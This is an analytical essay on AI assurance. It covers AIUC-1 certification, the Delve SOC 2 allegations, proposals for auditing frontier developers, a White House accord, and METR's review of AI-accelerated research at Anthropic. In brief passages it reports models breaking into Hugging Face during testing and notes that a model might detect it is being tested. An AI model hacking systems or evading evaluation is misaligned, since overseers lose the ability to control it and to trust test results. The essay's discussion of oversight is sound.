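The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the AIUC-1 certification in 2025 and promotes it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC maps the controls to the attacks in MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for agents.

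Accounts of who wrote the standard vary. Zeltser names AIUC as the author. The chief executive of Schellman (2026), an accounting firm that specialises in technology, attributed it to a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders. In its announcement, Schellman also says that AIUC developed it with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE. These accounts are compatible if AIUC drafted the standard and the others advised, but crediting a consortium makes it sound more impartial than saying that the company selling the certificate wrote it. The consortium had more than 250 members by August 2026. AIUC describes them as security leaders at large companies, so they probably know more about defending an agent than about being harmed by its mistakes.

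A supplier that wants the certificate chooses which agent to submit and which approved auditor to hire. AIUC then tests the agent with thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. The auditor collects evidence about the supplier's controls and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. Schellman became the first approved auditor in February 2026.

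The division of work is unusual compared with the older alternatives.

| Task | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | AICPA | ISO and IEC committee | AIUC, with its consortium |
| Approves the assessors | State licensing boards | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Collects the evidence | Accounting firm | Certifier | Approved auditor |
| Attacks the product to test it | Nobody, unless the supplier's controls include it | Nobody, unless the supplier's procedures include it | AIUC |
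| Issues the result | Accounting firm | Certifier | AIUC |
| Sells related insurance | Nobody | Nobody | AIUC |

AIUC-1's tests improve on both. AIUC tries to make the agent misbehave, then tests it again three months later, when the supplier may have changed the model. This retesting addresses the complaint that yearly audits are too slow for AI.

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which tools and data the certificate covers. He also notes that some controls in the safety and society areas call for judgment, and that a supplier can satisfy them with documents alone. The chatbot's contractor might therefore do well against attacks in English but address the needs of Spanish speakers only in a policy document.

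KPMG (2026) announced in August that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to get the certificate, for its AI product aIQ Capture. The product went through more than 900 tests, on subjects such as false answers and prompt injection. KPMG did not report how many tests the product failed or what result it needed to pass.

KPMG also joined the consortium that helps shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" with KPMG, without explaining what this would involve. If KPMG started auditing other companies against AIUC-1, it would be influencing the rules, holding a certificate under them and charging for audits based on them. This would resemble Microsoft's position in the European standards work, where its employees helped write requirements that Microsoft would have to meet. KPMG's reputation as an auditor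 would also be at stake, which might make it more careful, or more reluctant to criticise a certificate it holds.

### Can an insurer's losses keep its tests honest?

AIUC writes the framework, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies whose agents pass. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. *From Guardianship to Complicity* (Muzio, 2025) describes how investment banks could shop a security around the agencies for the highest rating, so an honest agency risked losing business.

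AIUC's founders answer that they would pay for their own mistakes, because AIUC, as the insurer, would cover losses on the agents it certifies. Most auditors in this field can't give as good an answer. The auditors in Gujarat lost nothing when a factory's emissions were higher than they had reported. But the argument's strength depends on how many certified companies buy the insurance.

As an invented example, suppose AIUC charges $20,000 for a certificate and is considering ten weak agents that a stricter test would fail. Each one it insures will cost it, on average, $60,000 more in claims than it brings in premiums. Passing all ten earns AIUC $200,000 in fees. If all ten buy insurance, AIUC loses $600,000 on the policies and would do better to fail them. If only two buy insurance, it loses $120,000 and still makes $80,000 by passing them all. With these numbers, AIUC gains financially from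 the stricter test only if at least four of the ten would buy a policy.

An insurer's losses also arrive late. Suppose an insurer has 50 policies and thinks each has a 2 percent chance of a claim in a year. If it is right, and the claims are independent, the chance of a year without claims is 36 percent (0.98⁵⁰). If the true risk is twice as high, the chance is still 13 percent (0.96⁵⁰). A first year without claims would therefore be weak evidence that the tests worked, and a start-up has to win customers and investors during that year. The claims may also not be independent, because one flaw in a language model could produce claims from many certified agents at once if they all use that model.

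Even an insurer that prices every policy perfectly cares only about the losses it has agreed to cover, and it can exclude risks that are hard to test. The applicant whom the welfare chatbot wrongly turned away never made a claim because she did not know the answer was false, and a harm that leads to no claim costs the insurer nothing. Insurance guards much better against an agent that deletes a customer's database, since the customer will notice and demand compensation.

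Part of the conflict would disappear if a different insurer relied on AIUC's certificates. That insurer would earn no fees from issuing them and would lose money if the tests were poor, so it would have good reason to ask for stricter tests. Some insurers already cover losses from malfunctioning AI, according to Consultancy.uk. AIUC could also support its founders' argument by publishing the claims against certified agents alongside those against similar uncertified agents.

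### Building a profession

The British government has tried to turn AI assurance into an industry with recognised qualifications and standards. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the British market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI, which would require growth of about 30 percent a year. In the foreword, the minister presents assurance mainly as a way to increase confidence, adoption and economic growth, and acknowledges that third-party assurance firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

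In June 2026 the UK government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for IT. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), the consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption. These aims can conflict when an assessor finds a serious fault in a system, because the finding may slow adoption, at least for a while.

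People who already work in AI assurance don't agree on what it is. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 professionals and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. The interviewees had experience of auditing AI, evaluating models, writing technical standards, or training and certifying people. The researchers asked what AI assurance is for, what a profession of outside assessors could contribute, and what would make assurance work well.

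The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should establish whether an AI system, the organisation behind it and the claims about it are trustworthy, but they described the work differently. Some with a background in financial services wanted to reserve "audit" for an examination with defined standards and consequences. Others used the word loosely because clients understood it. This disagreement means the expectation gap begins among assessors, before clients or the public read a report.

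Interviewees named three essential kinds of knowledge: technical skill, law and policy, and risk management. Few people have all three, so most interviewees thought a mixed team would do better than a generalist. Some also wanted social scientists on the team. One explained, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." A specialist in housing discrimination, for example, might know which fairness test suits software that allocates homes. The preference for mixed teams supports the accountants' plan to hire engineers, but it doesn't show that an accountant should lead the team.

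Interviewees generally wanted assessors to be certified but disagreed about who should certify them, and some doubted that certification would make assessments consistent enough to improve them. They also disagreed about whether standards help assessors know what to cover or discourage them from looking further. New York's bias audits suggest that standards can have both effects, since some auditors examined more than the law required and others did little more than fill in the table.

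Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks, because a person who can assess a bank's lending model may know little about social media. They also advise the industry to explain how assurance helps clients' business as well as accountability, since governments have become less keen on regulation. This advice is realistic, since clients pay for the work, but if assessors win contracts by promising to help sales, they will find it harder to deliver a report that hurts those sales. Fifteen interviews can reveal such disagreements but not how common each view is.

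In their glossary, the researchers call an assessment "second-party" if the assessor has a contract with the organisation it assesses, and "third-party" if it does not, as when a government appoints the assessor. By this definition, PwC checking a client's chatbot and Schellman auditing a supplier's agent are both second-party work. The market tends to ignore this distinction, and DSIT uses "third-party" for firms that sell their services to companies without the skills in house. Groves and colleagues admit that the line is often unclear in practice, but calling a paid assessor "third-party" can make it sound more independent than it is.

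### The Delve allegations

AI certificates are too new to have much of a record under commercial pressure. SOC 2 is older, and a dispute that began in March 2026 is a warning about this type of market, although it concerned reports on security and privacy controls rather than audits of AI safety.

Delve, a start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar assessments. In a March post titled *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer whose employer was a customer, accused the company of faking compliance. According to the post, Delve gave customers ready-made evidence of events that never happened, including minutes of board meetings, and wrote the conclusions for audit firms that signed without proper checks.

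According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a leaked spreadsheet of clients' audit reports showed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard wording, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had identical auditor conclusions, including a sentence with the same missing word.

Delve denied the accusations. It said that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for their opinions, and that the supposedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates. It also said customers could choose their own auditors.

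Templates could explain much of the repetition. Accountants use standard wording in their opinions so that readers notice differences, and a mistake in a template will appear in every report made from it. The identical text suggests a common source but can't show whether anyone tested the controls. A more serious allegation is that the conclusions were written before the periods they covered had ended. The auditors' dated working papers, with the samples they chose and the evidence they saw, would help settle that.

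In DeepDelver's one-sided account of the sale, Delve first quoted the writer's company $15,000 for SOC 2, then cut the price to $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test included, after the company said it was considering a competitor. DeepDelver admits that the company then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because its staff had no time to rewrite them. If that is typical, customers were not simply victims, since they wanted a report to show their own buyers and had little reason to pay extra for a stricter one.

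Several customers left. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Wispr Flow, 11x and Lovable. KPMG also lists Lovable, an AI company, among the holders of an AIUC-1 certificate. Delve and its backer Y Combinator had parted ways by 4 April, according to a timeline published by Infinity Compliance. Delve said its own investigation had found evidence of a breach by someone posing as a customer, and that it would stay in business. Its co-founder Karun Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and promised new auditors and free repeat audits. On 12 May, Fortune still described the matter as allegations in *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026), an article about another compliance start-up.

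Muzio's study of professional misconduct identifies "collective myopia" as one reason a bad report can pass unchallenged from one expert to the next. When the boundaries between professions or countries are too strong, each expert accepts the previous one's work because checking it is somebody else's job. Deloitte approved the accounts of Parmalat, an Italian food company, while relying on separate audits of its subsidiaries that it could not easily verify. Financial analysts then relied on the approved accounts, and 57 of 66 analysts' reports still recommended buying or holding the shares in the days before Parmalat's bankruptcy in 2003.

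If DeepDelver is right, the auditors relied on Delve's software, the customers relied on the auditors, and the customers' own buyers relied on the report, so each could say that someone else had checked. IANS advises companies to randomly pick five to ten of the controls they advertise and check that current evidence exists for them. A buyer could ask a supplier for the same evidence, but that takes longer than accepting a certificate.

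### The UK regulator's warning to audit firms

Boundaries can also be too weak. In the 1990s, Arthur Andersen and other large firms used cheap audits to get into a company and learn about its finances, then sold it more profitable consulting. They rewarded audit partners for finding consulting work, which gave those partners a reason not to upset the client. Muzio notes that the large firms rebuilt their advisory businesses after the post-Enron reforms, though not to the same extent.

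Auditors' AI tools create a new form of this temptation because they can now read all of a company's transactions and may turn up things its managers would like to know. On 16 November 2026 the FRC issued guidance on how auditors should protect their independence when they share such findings or let clients use the tools themselves. Hodge (2026), in *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, summarises the guidance as a warning to firms not to exaggerate their use of AI to sell clients extra services.

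Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, lists four threats to auditor independence in the guidance: management, self-review, self-interest and familiarity. If a firm audits the accounts of the chatbot's contractor and the firm's software shows that one employee both requests and approves payments, the auditor should report this weakness to the client. Where auditing standards require the report, it is part of the audit and does not threaten independence.

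The software also shows that the contractor loses money on small towns. If the auditor tells the managers this and they act on it, the auditor has come close to helping run the business (the management threat). Next year the same auditor will examine accounts that reflect its own advice (the self-review threat). Frequent tips on matters unrelated to the audit may make the auditor look too close to the managers (the familiarity threat). If the contractor doesn't have the software, the demonstration may look like a "basis for winning future work" (the self-interest threat).

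The guidance does not ban any of this outright. It explains existing rules without adding new ones, and auditors don't have to document a formal review of every finding. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that auditors had asked for help applying the rules. The guidance covers the AI that auditors use themselves, not their assurance of clients' AI. But a firm that audits a company's accounts can also learn which AI systems the company depends on and how badly it manages them, which would be a valuable sales lead for an AI assurance team.

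Muzio recommends strengthening some boundaries and opening others. AI assurance probably needs to separate judging a system more firmly from selling fixes for it, and to make exchange between accountants and engineers easier. Accounting firms have stronger independence rules but often lack engineers, while AIUC has technical tests but keeps most of the judging and selling within one company.

Muzio also names AI-related work as a field with uncertain boundaries, so practitioners may not know which rules apply or may choose the ones that suit them. The rules are also patchy. The FRC's guidance, for example, doesn't apply to a specialist that tests AI systems but audits no accounts, so such a firm can use its findings to sell repairs unless a law, contract or its own code forbids it.

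## Who may audit frontier AI developers, 2026

A firm that tests AI models but doesn't audit company accounts can set its own independence rules, as long as a frontier developer gives it access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. Most outsiders get no such access and work from public documents and released products.

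In 2026, several groups proposed replacing these private arrangements. Nearly all wanted someone outside the company to check its work, but they disagreed about who should do it and often suggested themselves.

### What a frontier audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors. Five work at AVERI, a research institute that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded to promote this kind of audit. Others work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models; UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products; and AIUC, the start-up that sells certificates and insurance for AI agents. These organisations stand to gain work or influence if developers accept the proposal. Some authors are academics with nothing to sell. Only Brundage, the corresponding author, necessarily endorses every claim in the paper.

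In a frontier audit, outside experts would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's SB 53 instead defines "frontier" by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

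Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including unreliability), theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. This range is much wider than the catastrophic dangers for which developers set their own thresholds. A model that gives worse benefits advice in Spanish would count as unintended behaviour, but an auditor at the developer would never see the welfare agency's outdated policy folder.

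The audit would also cover the company's computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Six months later, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. An auditor who looked only at released products would have had no reason to examine those tests.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, using a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

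| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A view of risk across the company, with more confidential material and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
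| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer states that no employee acting alone can copy its most capable model. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the security policy and question the people who enforce it. With more access, the auditor could compare a sample of login records with what staff said in interviews. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had edited the records beforehand, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for a whole AI company.

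An auditor might also need access to a model's internals, details of its training, the company's division of computing power between projects, and the minutes of safety decisions. To protect trade secrets, only part of the audit team might see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Another suggestion is to have an AI system summarise documents that the auditors may not read, but this would create a new problem if the audited developer had built that system.

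Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and a finding would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true, for instance after a major release. Automated monitoring would look for changes between full audits.

To guard against capture, auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard contract terms so that developers could not shop for the easiest assessor, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. People would have to wait before moving between developers and audit firms. An accreditation programme would certify auditors by level and specialty. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms and dates from the reforms after Enron. The government would have the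 final say on the non-profit's standards.

Brundage and colleagues want people to "urgently" explore alternatives to developers paying their auditors, but under their proposal the audits could begin before anyone finds one. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this is a serious weakness, since the plants there also had standards, a regulator and supposedly independent auditors.

### Government as the tester

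Governments could test the models themselves, which would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own auditors. In *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes from other industries. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to the inside of a model, because the stakes are high, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. They thought private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, security audits and tests that need only a model's answers. The public share of the work might require hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction, as it does in nuclear safety.

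The two camps are closer than they look, and Robert Trager of Oxford worked on both papers. Brundage and colleagues accept government approval of the standards but doubt that officials can be relied on to provide all the expertise and speed needed. Stein and colleagues worry more about leaving private firms to verify the most dangerous capabilities.

A 2026 framework for frontier AI would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, responsible for evaluating models before release, but would not give it the means to do the job. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, objected that CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore not delay any releases. The framework also left "severe risk" undefined, although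 its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the term. The think tank compared this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law passed, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

By mid-September there were enough such plans for the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) to survey them across state and federal bills, executive actions and industry schemes. The survey warns that it remains notoriously hard to design a test that measures what the assessor wants to know and that experts have not agreed on which risks matter most, problems that naming an assessor doesn't solve.

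### What six companies signed

Two weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The whole document, signatures included, is two pages long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits":

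1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls are operating as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
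4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the four layers into law. Until then the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino.

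An accountant would recognize most of this language, and the third layer closely resembles a SOC 2 report on whether a supplier's controls worked. But "as intended" means as the company intended. If a developer plans to review one in every thousand of its agents' actions and always does, an auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended. An evaluator would be more likely to check whether an agent could do something dangerous in the other 999. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" permits either kind of assessment.

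On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced deadlines. Each company is to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the year, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Accord's wording was "partner with", and it allowed an evaluator instead of an auditor. A press statement doesn't amend the Accord, so an evaluator presumably still qualifies. But "hire" suggests that the developer will choose and pay the assessor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

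Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company must also form its internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then too. The auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to check, and the companies have set no date for finishing the audits.

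### Rival claims to the vacancy

Assurance firms quickly noticed that the Accord does not define the assessor. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) objected that it does not say who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gave the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai proposed minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, outside review of the assessors' quality, and accreditation "where appropriate".

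This is good advice, as HireVue's use of its audit shows. It also benefits Schellman, which Fortune notes sells the accredited AI assurance the article discusses. Desai praises a new joint offering from the accountants' institute and AIUC that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, and Schellman can sell both. But Desai does not try to exclude technical evaluators. The article says that assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, technical evaluators understand models and attacks, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

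Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the competing assessment firm A-LIGN, is even more open about its interest. It argues that a credible audit market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." A firm that spends more on its audits would welcome a rule that makes its rivals do the same. The public would also benefit if the extra spending produced better evidence.

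EY addressed the companies' directors in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which urges boards to oversee AI more actively. EY sells both audits and risk consulting, and one of the four people who wrote the article is a partner in risk consulting. If EY helped a board design its oversight and also served as the outside auditor reporting to that board, it would be judging its own advice, which is the self-review threat that Britain's audit regulator described in November.

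Specialist evaluators base their claim to audit developers on their knowledge of how models fail. An accountant can confirm that a developer ran a test for dangerous capabilities on schedule and that a manager signed the result, but this is of little use if the test was too easy or the model detected that it was being tested. Evaluators also stand to gain from an official role. They need access to unreleased models, which only the developers can give them, and the role would make that access harder to refuse.

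| Proposal | Who qualifies | Who pays | Who sees the result | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Independent experts, accredited by level and specialty | Unsettled; they want alternatives to payment by the developer | Board and executives in full, sometimes regulators; others may get a summary or redacted version | The auditor makes recommendations; government buyers could require audits |
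| CAISI testing before release | CAISI | CAISI does the work, so its capacity sets the limit | CAISI, as the evaluator | CAISI cannot block release |
| White House Accord | An undefined "auditor or evaluator" | The developer "hires" the auditor | The board committee | The company fixes the problem under the committee's supervision |
| Desai | Assessors with minimum qualifications | The developer, with conflicts of interest disclosed | Boards, regulators and customers | The developer decides whether to test further, correct the fault or restrict release |

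Under the last three proposals, a developer could still release a model after receiving a damning report on it. The report would matter only if someone with power over the company, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, read it and acted on it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed recent example of what an evaluator can do with real access. Anthropic sets thresholds for certain risks, including automated research, and METR's work concerned whether AI had reached that threshold by doubling the company's usual rate of progress.

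In the first attempt, made with less access, METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report also drew on internal tests and monitoring that the public saw only in summary. METR had seen some of this material through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

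METR had people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff involved were equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

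METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its main evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, on which progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

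Readers soon dropped some of these qualifications and drew large conclusions from the study, although they could not see its best evidence. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the limit to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported the uncertainty but also wrote that a naive extrapolation put AI systems able to improve themselves less than a year away.

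Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a description of how one company doubled its speed might well help others do the same, and METR itself was worried about the acceleration. But the same right would let a company remove whatever embarrassed it. METR had negotiated some protection in return. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

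The assessors' access was useful even without publishing the evidence, because they could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

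The public sentence was accurate if one takes the estimate at face value, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the gap is 1.5 percent, and METR's uncertainty about its estimate was many times larger. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nothing had gone wrong with Anthropic's procedure, so checking it would not have caught the problem, which was found by someone who understood the measurement and had read both versions.

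METR published its view that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In its amended securities filing, Anthropic based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that METR was right about the July models. METR's review may have forced the decision, but the timing alone can't establish that.

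METR's work seems to go well beyond a review of public documents and partway to AAL-2 by the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, but it covered only one question rather than the whole company. METR could not rule out that Anthropic had withheld something. Anthropic also chose to give METR access, which a developer with more to hide might not have done.

### Does a reputation keep an assessor honest?

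In *AI Gatekeepers*, Katja Langenbucher, a professor of banking and financial regulation at Goethe University, doubts that new specialist AI assessors can be trusted in the way established audit firms are. Langenbucher starts from the theory of gatekeepers in financial markets. Investors can't inspect a company's books, so they rely on an auditor to vouch for the books. The auditor's reputation is at stake, and it would lose far more from a scandal than it could earn from one dishonest client. Specialist assessors know more about AI, but most have no such reputation to lose. Langenbucher argues that it can therefore be rational for them to please clients with overly positive certificates.

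In a hypothetical case, a developer offers $2 million for an audit and expects a favorable result, and a lenient report has a 10 percent chance of being exposed later. An established firm with $100 million of other business at stake faces an expected loss of $10 million, so it should refuse to be lenient. A new firm with $5 million at stake faces an expected loss of $500,000, which leaves it with an expected gain of $1.5 million.

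The record does not divide neatly between old and new firms. Arthur Andersen had one of the best reputations in accounting, yet it approved Enron's accounts, because a partner who wins fees from a client does not personally bear the whole loss if the firm is ruined. METR is a newcomer, yet it published two unwelcome reviews of Anthropic's risk reports within six months. Its conduct is better explained by what it stood to gain and lose than by its age. METR took no fee, and its standing with researchers and donors depends on being willing to criticise, though it could lose access to Anthropic. The theory therefore applies best to new firms that depend on their clients' fees.

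Assessors may also depend on their clients' good opinion. The Accord has six signatories, which already meet to discuss standards. In such a small market, an auditor known for being difficult might run out of clients before the public learned of its integrity. Large firms can face the same pressure, since EY has earned fees from both Google and Meta for auditing their services under European law.

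### What could take the place of reputation

Langenbucher prefers accreditation and rules on independence, modelled on those for the bodies that check products under the EU AI Act, together with something like an audit committee between the assessor and the client. Accreditation would keep out plainly incompetent firms and give new ones something to lose. But whoever writes the entry requirements will influence who gets the work. Schellman and EY will easily meet a requirement for years of experience in testing controls, but METR may not. If the requirements include published research on model capabilities, the accountants will have to hire researchers. Accreditation also takes time. The standard for certifiers of AI management systems appeared 19 months after the standard they certify against, whereas the Accord's signatories gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor.

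Courts could make assessors pay for harm that follows a favourable report. Langenbucher opposes strict liability, under which an assessor would pay even if it had been careful. Financial auditors can cite settled accounting principles in their defence, but nobody has settled what "fairness" or "explainability" requires. An assessor facing unlimited claims would check everything, at great expense. A small non-profit would probably decline to assess the risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Liability for negligence is more promising, but a court would first need some idea of what a competent assessor does. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practice, which would give assessors a reason to write that practice down.

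Paying assessors through a third party would most directly address the problem seen in Gujarat. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the assessors. The sums need not be large. METR's study took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. A similar study at each of the six signatories would take 165 person-weeks, a little over three years of one person's time. Experts and access are likely to be scarcer than money. Few organisations can do this work, so assigning them at random would make little difference at first, and developers would have to accept assessors who may have spent the previous month working inside a rival.

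Publishing an assessment's scope and limits would be the easiest change. Langenbucher suggests that assessors jointly disclose their methods and standards, while each client receives a short certificate or score. That protects confidential details, but readers tend to over-interpret compact scores. METR's table of missing evidence is less convenient but less misleading. The developer still decides what is secret, so someone else would need to read the full report and judge whether the cuts were justified. Under the Accord, only members of the developer's own board are assured of seeing the assessors' reports. The six companies could change that in the contracts they sign by 31 December, without waiting for a law or an accreditation scheme.
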